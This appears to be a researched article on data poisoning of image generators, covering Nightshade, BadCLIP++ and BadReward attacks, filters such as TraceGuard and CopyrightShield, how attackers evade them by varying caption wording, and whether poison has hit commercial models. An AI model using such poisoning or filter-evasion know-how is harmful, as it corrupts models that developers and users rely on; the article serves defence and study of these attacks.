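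A gradient is the change that one training example would make to the network. Shan and colleagues calculated it for every image-caption pair in a dataset with 1% poison, then used a one-class support vector machine, a program that draws a boundary around typical examples, to find the outliers. This method found less of the poison than the loss filter and takes more computing, since the developer has to calculate the gradient as well as the error.

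A filter that finds 47% of 300 poisoned pairs leaves 159, which is still more than Nightshade needs. To get 100 pairs past it, an attacker has to supply about 190. A dirty-label attacker has to add many more, because only one pair in nine gets through. If the loss and matching filters made independent errors, using both would leave about 84 of the 300 Nightshade pairs, still enough for the attack to succeed most of the time. Using both would also discard up to 19% of the clean data.

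### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a new batch contains 100,000 clean pairs and 300 poisoned ones. A filter that finds 47% of the poisoned pairs (its recall) and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones (its false positive rate) would flag 141 poisoned pairs and 10,000 clean ones. Only 1.4% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned. Someone reviewing them by eye would have to look at about 72 pictures for each poisoned one, and would probably not recognise it.

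Shan and colleagues report much higher precision (the share of flagged pairs that are poisoned), at 73% for the loss filter and 63% for the matching filter. Precision depends on how much clean data a test includes. If the 141 poisoned pairs caught by the loss filter were 73% of those it flagged, it also flagged about 52 clean pairs. Those were 10% of the clean pairs, so the test had only about 520 clean pairs for every 300 poisoned ones. The same calculation for the matching filter gives about 830. Poison therefore made up roughly 27% to 37% of the test data, compared with 0.3% of the batch above.

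Recall and the false positive rate are better guides to a real dataset, because neither depends on the ratio of clean to poisoned pairs. The filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.14%, with the same recall, for half of the pairs it flags in the batch to be poisoned. A developer with plenty of data might accept 10,000 false alarms and drop every flagged pair. Dropping them would do more harm to a collection of rare subjects, where the unusual pictures may be the reason for collecting it.

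### Counting words

Poisoning a word adds image-caption pairs whose captions contain it, so a curator can count words and look for sudden increases. Counting takes little compute, but it needs a stable baseline, and word frequencies change with the news, fashions and the sites a crawler visits.

Concept frequencies also vary by chance. Shan and colleagues drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B and repeated this ten times. On average, more than 19.2% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples. Adding 300 poisoned pairs to the small model's training data changed the frequency of more than 91% of the poisoned concepts by less than 30%.

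The count could be more useful for a small update. In an update of 100,000 random pairs, a hundred poisoned pairs would multiply the usual number related to "alien" by nine and double the number for "dragon", but raise the number for "portrait" by only 3%. So the count works best for rare words, which are also the easiest to poison. It would be nearly useless on a web-scale collection if attackers need to add only 2% to the related clean data, as the tests on the small model suggest.

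### What poisoned pairs have in common

TraceGuard relies on the fact that a few hundred pairs can change a model only if they push it in the same direction. Write ε for the poison's share of the data and κ for the smallest change that counts as a successful attack. Let I(z) be the combined push from poisoned pairs that share a pattern z, such as a phrase or a false association, and let m be the number of such patterns. R covers any effect that belongs to no single pattern. If |R| is smaller than κ, then for at least one pattern

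I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (ε · m)

The smaller the poison's share, the stronger this push has to be. Nightshade fits this description because each of its pairs combines a plain caption with the features of a typical cat. But a curator can't calculate I(z) without knowing which pairs are poisoned. TraceGuard instead uses CLIP to turn every picture and caption into a vector, then measures six features that a shared push might leave in the data.

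| Feature | What it measures for each pair |
|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | How similar the caption is to the captions of the ten most similar pictures |
| Text-to-image support | How similar the picture is to the pictures of the ten most similar captions |
| Neighbour disagreement | Whether moving to similar pictures and then to similar captions leads to different pairs than the reverse order |
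| Support gap | How much less similar the neighbours in one medium are in the other |
| Phrase frequency | How much of the dataset shares the most common phrase in the caption |
| Erasure gain | How much better the caption fits those of similar pictures after losing one phrase |

A photograph of a chandelier with a caption about a bird gets low image-to-text support, because the ten most similar photographs have captions about chandeliers. An unpoisoned pair can also look odd on one feature, so TraceGuard builds five rankings from the six features and counts how many rankings place each pair in the top 10%. The average count across the whole dataset is 0.5.

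The program then selects how much to remove by scoring the top 1%, 2%, 5% and so on of one of the rankings. The score for a share p is p · (c − 2), where c is the average count inside the group minus the average outside it. In an invented example, the top 5% average 4 and the rest 0.32, so c is 3.68 and the score is 0.084. The top 10% average 3 and the rest 0.22, which gives 0.078, so the program selects 5%. It may then replace this group with a more distinct one, such as all pairs that share an uncommon phrase.

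The main tests covered 19 attacks on models that match pictures with text or answer questions about pictures. The table gives the averages for TraceGuard and three other filters. VDC uses a vision-language model to check whether each text matches its picture, and the local-density filter searches for pairs with unusual neighbourhoods.

| Filter | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|
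| CLIP score | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| Local density | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |

At its average rates, TraceGuard would remove 295 of the 300 poisoned pairs from the batch, along with 5,400 of the 100,000 clean pairs. The five remaining poisoned pairs would almost certainly be too few for Nightshade to work, but other attacks can succeed with very little poison. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time.

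#### Where TraceGuard fails

An attacker who knows the filtering method can vary the wording of the poisoned captions. In one attack on an image-search model, switching between two phrasings cut the share of poison removed from 100% to 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. But hiding the poison can weaken it. In another attack, BadCLIP++, changes to both pictures and text hid 99% of the poison but lowered the attack's success rate from 87% to 8% even when no filter was used.

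The filter's performance also depends on the rest of the dataset. In the main test, it found every BadCLIP++ pair when these made up about 0.3% of the data. In a separate test with newly sampled data, it found none at any of the four poison rates below 5%. When the researchers mixed four attacks in one dataset, the filter found at least 90% of the poison from three of them and almost none from BadCLIP++. A web collection could easily contain poison from several unrelated people.

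TraceGuard also removed data from clean datasets, including 5% to 10% of three collections and 20% of a mixture of four sources. Within the mixture, the loss ranged from 6% of one source to 41% of another, so the filter could remove much of a clean source just because it differs from the rest.

The results for Shadowcast are probably the most relevant to Nightshade, since Shadowcast also uses plausible pairs to make a model confuse one concept with another. The CLIP score filter found none of Shadowcast's poison, while TraceGuard found all of it. But with two of the four alternative encoders tested, TraceGuard found only 2% and 3% of the poison. With a third, it found all the poison but also removed half of the clean data.

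TraceGuard may do worse on Nightshade itself. Its default encoder is a CLIP model, which Nightshade's perturbations hardly affect. A poisoned image of a bird would have other bird images as neighbours, with captions about birds, so most of TraceGuard's six features would look normal. The plain captions might still stand out. Using the generator's own image encoder could expose the mismatch, but that encoder's features capture layout and texture more than meaning, so images with similar features don't always show similar subjects.

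TraceGuard took roughly three to four hours on a dataset of about 592,000 pairs, using Nvidia H100 graphics cards. If the time grew in proportion to the dataset's size, 100 million pairs would take three to four weeks on the same hardware. A large company could afford to run it, but would have less reason to if the filter removed a fifth of its clean data.

### Pictures with honest captions

The hidden-logo attack and the attack that cuts a copyrighted picture into pieces both use accurate captions. To find such poison, a curator has to look for something repeated in pictures that otherwise have little in common.

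A curator can use a general object detector to cut out anything that resembles a logo, then compare the cut-outs with each other. This works without knowing in advance which logo to look for. Famous brands will produce many matches, but an unknown mark that appears on mugs, shields and castle walls, all from one publisher, is much more suspicious.

An ordinary search for near-duplicates compares whole pictures, so it is little help against the copyright attack. In tests of that attack on Pokémon pictures, the closest poisoned picture had an average similarity of 0.44 to the copyrighted one, compared with 0.49 for the closest clean picture, so the search would have ranked a clean picture above the poisoned one.

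CopyrightShield, by Guo and colleagues, uses the phrases in a caption to locate objects in a picture, cuts them out and compares only those areas. In the Midjourney test with 10% poison, lowering the threshold for flagging a picture from 0.35 to 0.30 raised recall from 57% to 64% but cut precision from 88% to 63%. Precision would fall much further in a larger dataset where poison is rarer. At the error rates measured with the 0.35 threshold, the program would flag about 67 of 118 poisoned pictures, along with about 500 of 60,000 clean ones.

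CopyrightShield can't screen data before training, but a curator could isolate the main objects in every picture and search for the same object in many different scenes. Two dozen scenes with the same piece of a copyrighted picture should form a noticeable cluster. Clip art and product photographs would also form clusters, so someone would have to review the results.

### Where the pictures came from

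A curator who knows the source of every picture can examine suspicious sources together and remove all the pictures from any that turn out to be malicious. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners published guidance on protecting AI data (CISA, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). Its advice on third-party data includes checks on origin, digital signatures and proof of the supplier's identity, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI* adds that curators should verify file hashes and regularly download their sources again. The ten recommendations are primarily for government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices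 for AI Systems* (2025), so companies that train image generators are not the main audience.

These measures work better against attackers who replace a picture after a curator has chosen it than against those who publish a poisoned picture from the start. An artist can truthfully sign a picture they poisoned with Nightshade, because a signature only proves who supplied the file.

Curators can still use a source's history to decide where to look first. A domain that changed hands after the dataset's makers collected its captions is suspicious, and so is a new site whose pictures all show the same unusual object. This approach works best when one attacker publishes everything in a few places, but it works poorly when hundreds of artists each post a few poisoned pictures on long-established portfolios.

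#### Training with and without a source

If a source looks suspicious, a developer can train one copy of the model with it and another without it, then compare what they produce. Both copies should train on the same amount of data, since having less can also change a model. *TraceGuard* describes a similar comparison for the BadCLIP++ attack, which succeeded 88.7% of the time with all the data and 88.8% after the researchers removed pairs at random. Removing the same number of pairs selected by TraceGuard cut the success rate to 4.2%, so the improvement came from which pairs were removed.

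One run of each kind may not be enough, because results can vary between runs. For the attack on the image-search model, three runs that differed only in their random starting conditions had an average success rate of 34%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Poison from many sources is also hard to trace by leaving out one site at a time. If 300 poisoned pairs come evenly from 30 sites, leaving out one site still leaves 290. The developer would have to leave out large groups of sites at once, and the model might fail whichever half of the sites it trained on.

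This comparison is practical for a small update but far too expensive to repeat for a web-scale model trained from scratch. A developer could run the test on a smaller model, but the poison might affect the two models differently.

### Poison in later preference data

Many developers train a generator on preference data as a last step, using people's choices of the better of two pictures for a prompt. This can weaken earlier poison. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw Donald Trump when asked for a joker, and training on clean preference data gradually reduced the effect.

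The BadReward attack poisons the preference data itself. It alters an ordinary picture so that an encoder used in training detects an extra feature, such as eyeglasses, then pairs the altered picture with a worse-looking one. People choose the better-looking picture and so reward the hidden feature. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the share of SDXL's pictures that showed eyeglasses for prompts about old people rose from 27% to 97%.

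Six statistical detectors each found less than 7% of the poison at a false positive rate of 1%, and at most 23.8% at 5%. Human reviewers flagged only one of 120 poisoned pairs. The BadReward attack requires the attacker to submit pictures for people to compare, so a developer can block it by generating both pictures itself and asking people only to choose between them.

### A workable order for screening

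A curator can start with the checks that need little compute and leave trial training until last. The loss and gradient filters aren't worth the extra compute, because they found no more of Nightshade's poison than caption matching did.

1. **Record each picture's source and verify its hash where one exists.** Domains that have changed hands need a fresh check of both picture and caption. Carlini and colleagues showed how cheaply an attacker can buy such domains.
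2. **Compare every original caption with its picture.** The CLIP filter found 89% of dirty-label poison. Captions from a captioner need the same check.
3. **Run a detector for known perturbation tools.** LightShed finds nearly all Nightshade pictures, according to its makers, but may miss those from unfamiliar tools.
4. **Search each source for repeated logos, objects and phrases.** The evidence for this step is thinner, since Jang and colleagues gave no detection rate for their test of GPT-4o on groups of pictures. TraceGuard's rankings can help decide which sources to inspect first. They shouldn't delete data automatically, given how much clean data TraceGuard removed.
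5. **Compare word counts with those of earlier batches.** A sharp rise in a rare word doesn't prove that someone has poisoned it, but it gives the curator a list of words to test.
6. **Train a trial copy and prompt it for those words, their close relatives and a range of unrelated subjects.** A dog that looks like a cat, or a logo that keeps appearing in unrelated pictures, is direct evidence of a problem even if every earlier check missed it. The developer can then repeat the training without the suspected sources, before updating the model that customers use.

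## Have poisoned images affected any commercial image generator?

Artists have been able to download Nightshade since January 2024, but as of December 2026 there is no documented case of their poisoned images damaging a commercial image generator. No company appears to have reported such damage, and no outside researcher appears to have traced a released model's mistakes to Nightshade.

Many users would notice severe damage to a common word, such as prompts for dogs producing images that look like cats, but slight damage to a rare word could easily go unnoticed. Unpoisoned models make mistakes too, so someone who gets a bad picture of an alien has no reason to suspect poisoning and will usually try again.

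### Reports that sound like evidence

The closest thing to an official record is the OECD's *Artists Use Data Poisoning to Sabotage AI Image Generators* (2023), an entry in its AI incident monitor. According to the entry, artists are poisoning the data behind Midjourney and DALL-E, causing the models to produce wrong or nonsensical pictures. But the entry is dated 17 December 2023, about a month before the public could download Nightshade. The AI-written summary identifies no damaged version of any model, and the case is listed on the basis of what poisoning could plausibly cause.

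An article from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, warns that old faults such as badly drawn hands "could return" and that poisoned pictures of a Ferrari could affect images of other makes of car. Both are predictions, and the second follows from the bleed-through that Shan and colleagues measured in the laboratory.

In an October 2023 MIT Technology Review article, reposted by AIPressRoom as *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*, Cornell University security researcher Vitaly Shmatikov said that researchers had not yet seen poisoning attacks on modern models in the wild. Nightshade's release could have changed that, and its makers would have every reason to publicise a success. The home page of the same laboratory's *Glaze* project announces new versions and an award for Shan, but no affected commercial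 model.

### From downloads to damage

A poisoned image can affect an image generator only if an artist downloads the poisoning program, treats an image with it and posts the result online. A crawler then has to collect the image, and the image has to pass curation and change the images a model generates. Of these steps, only the number of downloads is well known.

People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. By March 2025, Nightshade had over two million downloads and Glaze had over five million, according to Chicago Magazine. The University of Cambridge gave a combined figure of almost nine million in June 2025. The newest figure, more than 13 million downloads across 170 countries, comes from an undated speaker biography by LightBox Expo, *Ben Y. Zhao*.

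The combined download totals for Glaze and Nightshade overstate the amount of poison, because Nightshade accounted for less than a third of the downloads in March 2025 and Glaze does little to a large shared model. Downloads also don't show how many people use the programs or how often. Someone who installs every new version may be counted several times, and someone who tries a program once counts as much as an artist who treats every picture.

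Nobody has published a count of the pictures that artists have treated. In a survey for the *Glaze* paper, over 88% of 1,156 artists said they would like to use that tool, but treating images can be slow. The illustrator Mignon Zakuga says in Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works* that a single image can take hours. For *GLEAN*, an attempt to clean Glazed pictures on a student-sized budget, treating a large set of WikiArt paintings with Glaze would have taken four to seven months on one graphics card.

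Some artists post poisoned work. Zakuga runs each new piece through Nightshade and then Glaze before uploading it. Kim Van Deun, the Belgian fantasy illustrator whose email led the Chicago group to start work on Glaze, told Chicago Magazine that she prefers Nightshade for the pictures she puts online. Zhao told Scientific American that hundreds of thousands of people had downloaded the program and begun using it, but he gave no separate figure for how many were using it.

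There is also no published count of Nightshade images in any web-scale collection. The images carry no label, so a curator can't search for them by name. Studies of the perturbations don't provide a count either, because researchers usually add the perturbations themselves. Martin and colleagues, for instance, prepared all the images in their two sets, one of 36 and one of 42.

Images by artists who use Nightshade may also be harder to scrape than other images. These artists care about AI training, so they are more likely to block crawlers or put their work behind a log-in page. Gautam Kamath, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, recommends a blocking tool to artists in the Scientific American article. Blocking crawlers protects an artist's pictures but also keeps the poisoned ones out of the training set.

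#### Are there enough users?

Curation that drops 96% of all pictures without regard to poison removes clean and poisoned dragon pictures at the same rate, so it doesn't change the poisoned share. If poisoned dragon pictures must number about 2% of the clean ones, as tests on a small model suggest, we can roughly estimate how many treated pictures artists would need to have posted.

As a stand-in for a new crawl, the table uses the 2.3 billion image-caption pairs that early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on. The last column assumes two million treated pictures, based on guesses that one in ten of Nightshade's two million downloads led to a regular user and that each of these users posted ten treated pictures.

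| Concept | Clean related pairs | Poisoned pictures needed | Share of the two million treated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 276,000 | 5,500 | 0.3% |
| dragon | 2.4 million | 48,000 | 2.4% |
| portrait | 75 million | 1.5 million | 75% |

Fantasy artists could conceivably have posted 48,000 treated images of dragons, and "alien" would be easier to poison, but poisoning "portrait" is not feasible. The number of downloads therefore doesn't show whether poisoning has had an effect.

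Most of the other assumptions favour the artists. All the dragons have to shift towards the same destination concept, the crawler has to collect treated pictures as readily as clean ones, and the perturbations have to work on the developer's image encoder. If poison has to equal 9% of the clean pictures, the upper end of the range allowed by the small model's results, "dragon" would need about 215,000 treated pictures, more than a tenth of the total.

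### What the companies have said

Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI did not reply when MIT Technology Review asked in October 2023 how they might respond to data-poisoning attacks, according to a copy of the article published by the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

The magazine later contacted the companies behind DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and only OpenAI answered. 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson avoided the subject of data poisoning but said the company keeps working to protect its systems from "this type of abuse". The remark is weak evidence that the tools work, although 80 Level, a website for game and digital artists, took it as a sign that they do. The spokesperson mentioned no damage, and a company can object to an attack or prepare for one without having suffered it.

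Adobe has said little relevant beyond promoting Firefly as a model trained on pictures it has the right to use. Using such pictures reduces its exposure to poisoned images scraped from the web, although a contributor to a licensed library could still upload a poisoned one. Neither Google nor Midjourney appears to have said publicly whether poison has affected its models. Microsoft's statement that it saw no security impact concerned the attack on its captioning service, not Nightshade.

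Technical documents offer little more evidence. MONET's makers mostly describe filters for quality and safety, and commercial developers often disclose less. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that these developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data, which makes it hard to tell how much current models still rely on LAION.

More information could emerge from court records. The judgment in the Getty case drew on internal messages in which Stability AI's staff discussed unwanted watermarks. Messages about a word that suddenly stopped working in prompts, together with a batch of treated pictures, would be strong evidence of poisoning. Zhao is a technical expert in several class actions over AI, according to his LightBox Expo biography, so at least one person close to the litigation would recognise such evidence. No such evidence has become public,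 though courts often restrict what experts may disclose.

### Why there may be nothing to see

The oldest models were trained too early to have learned from pictures that artists treated with a poisoning program released in 2024. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION-Aesthetics, and OpenAI released DALL-E 3 in 2023.

Old data can also protect newer models. MONET dates from 2026, but most of its pairs come from LAION and COYO, whose lists of web addresses date from 2022. A picture that an artist first posted in 2024 can't be on those lists. But if an artist replaced an old file with a treated version at the same address, anyone who downloaded the pictures later would get the treated version.

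Another explanation is that too few people take part. The heise online article *Like peeing in the sea* reports that Xe Iaso, whose company sells a different way of protecting online content, compared poisoning training data to peeing in the sea. The comparison is fair for someone acting alone, but it leaves out concept sparsity, since poisoned images of dragons are diluted only by other images of dragons and closely related subjects. Zhao said in the 2023 article that attackers would need thousands of poisoned samples to do real damage to larger models, many more than the hundred used in the laboratory.

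Poor transfer is probably a stronger explanation for models built since 2024. Nightshade's published tests used models from 2023 or earlier, whereas many current generators have more detailed encoders, undisclosed encoders or no encoder at all. Micah Goldblum, a computer scientist at New York University who has developed similar tools, told Scientific American that changes in future models could make these tools obsolete.

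It is less likely that companies are systematically removing Nightshade. They could have built a detector like LightShed, but there is no public evidence that any of them runs one. General filters for image quality and captions would miss much of the poison.

Developers may also have caught some damage before release, which can't be ruled out because it would leave no public trace. But developers are most likely to notice failures on words in their standard tests, and those tend to be common words, which are the hardest to poison. Both developers and the public could miss a fault in a rare word.

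These explanations can all be partly true. In a generator trained on recent web images, poisoned images most likely make up a small share of the training data for most concepts and lose much of their effect on an encoder they weren't designed for. This is an inference from laboratory tests, since nobody outside the companies has measured the share of poisoned images or their loss of effect in a commercial model.

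### Costs, avoided sites and licences

Poisoned images could change how companies behave even if they never damaged a model. A developer might pay for extra screening, stop collecting pictures from sites that artists use, or buy a licence. Zhao thinks higher training costs could encourage licensing, which Scientific American describes as a theoretical possibility. It remains theoretical, and no company appears to have said that it changed its budget, sources or contracts because of Nightshade.

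Companies also had other reasons to license images before Nightshade existed. Adobe introduced Firefly in March 2023, seven months before Shan and colleagues posted their paper. Lawsuits are a more obvious reason. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and a company that fears a similar claim has good reason to buy licences whether or not anyone has poisoned the images. Attributing a particular deal to poisoning would require evidence such as an internal email or a negotiator's testimony that mentions it.

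Outsiders also can't tell why a crawler's operator leaves out an artists' platform. The operator might fear Nightshade, or might leave the platform out because its owner objects, it blocks the crawler or its pictures are legally risky.

Some indirect effects are easier to trace. Chicago Magazine reports that entertainment companies have approached the Chicago laboratory about protecting their material. Several research groups have worked on tools for cleaning altered images. Soon after Glaze's release, someone anonymously reported it as a virus, which led security software to flag the download. Zhao blames "tech bros", but nobody knows who did it. These reactions show that people take the tools seriously, but not that any developer has paid more for data.

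### Looking for treated pictures in public datasets

Researchers could start by scanning a recent web collection for poisoned images. Foerster and colleagues report almost perfect detection of Nightshade, but poisoned images are probably so rare that even a very accurate detector could flag more clean images than poisoned ones. If one image in 100,000 were poisoned and the detector wrongly flagged one clean image in 10,000, a scan of a million images would flag about 10 poisoned images and 100 clean ones.

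Researchers could measure those false alarms by running the detector on pictures saved before 2023. These can't contain Nightshade, so every one it flags is a mistake. They could scan a million of these and a million recent pictures from similar sites, then compare how many are flagged in each set. They should also upload some treated pictures to popular art platforms, download them again and check how many the detector still finds, since resizing and compression may weaken the pattern.

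Researchers could scan a sample of artists' portfolios separately from the rest of the web and record what each poisoned picture shows. They could then estimate what share of the pictures of a concept such as "dragon" are poisoned. The scan would supply the missing figures on how many poisoned pictures are posted and scraped, but it couldn't show whether a company used them or whether they changed a model.

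### Planting words that nobody uses

A research group could test the later links by making up names for 60 imaginary animals and drawing several hundred pictures of each. It would publish the pictures for 20 randomly chosen names untreated. The pictures for another 20 would be published with Nightshade perturbations that all push towards the same familiar object, such as a teapot. The last 20 would stay offline as controls.

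A year or two later, the group would prompt new models for all 60 names. If a model drew the right animals for many of the untreated names but none of the controls, its developer must have collected the pictures. If it also drew teapots for the treated names, the poison worked. If it instead drew the right animals for the treated names, the pictures were in the training data but the perturbations failed.

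A few hundred pictures per name is a reasonable number to try, because Stable Diffusion began to reproduce little-known people's likenesses and artists' styles at about that number. One or two would probably achieve nothing. *When AI art has no author* (Gordon, 2026) reports that removing individual pictures didn't change the output in an MIT study of whether outputs can be traced to training pictures.

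A complete failure would be harder to interpret, because the crawler might have missed the pages or a captioner might have replaced the invented names with ordinary descriptions. The group could reduce the second risk by printing each name on a small sign inside the picture, since some captioners copy visible text. Invented names also limit the harm, because no ordinary user would type them. However, the poisoned pictures would not have to compete with clean ones of the same name, so a success would show that Nightshade can work on that model, but not how many poisoned pictures it takes to corrupt "dragon".

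### Comparing versions of a model

The third test compares the images that a company's older and newer models generate when prompted with the names of artists whose work is heavily poisoned. The fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski would be an obvious candidate because Midjourney users have typed his name up to 150,000 times a month, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*. But the researchers would first have to find out whether he and the other artists poison their pictures, and since when. They would also need a comparison group of equally well-known artists who don't.

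If the newer model imitated an artist less well, that would not be enough to show that poisoned images had affected it, because other changes would have the same effect. After ChatGPT users made large numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli in 2025, OpenAI announced safeguards that block some requests for the styles of living artists. A developer might also have honoured an artist's opt-out, or a captioner might have left the artist's name out of the new captions.

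Nightshade should leave a more specific trace, because it shifts all pictures of a subject towards one other subject, its target. Researchers should therefore test the subjects these artists paint as well as their names, and check whether the wrong pictures resemble Nightshade's known targets. Many things could make a generator's dragons look worse, but poisoning becomes a much better explanation if the dragons drift towards Nightshade's target for dragons and closely related creatures do the same.

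Detecting a small effect takes many pictures. Researchers would need around 900 from each version of a model to tell a failure rate of 12% from a clean model's 8% with reasonable confidence. Models with public weights are best for this because anyone can rerun old versions with the same settings. Commercial services retire versions and may rewrite prompts, so researchers would have to start saving pictures now to have something to compare with later.

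*Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* (May, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has been signing invented New Yorker cartoons with the names of real cartoonists, including the "BLOPER" that Brendan Loper puts on his work. This is evidence that Nightshade or Glaze failed only if the cartoonist used the tools and the model learned the signature from treated pictures rather than from the many older ones already online.

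80 Level argues that only the developers could give a definitive answer. They could certainly answer fastest, by running a detector over their training data, publishing the number of treated pictures for each concept and training a trial model without those pictures. But outsiders could still get a clear answer from the planted words if a model drew the right animals for names with untreated pictures and teapots for names with treated ones.
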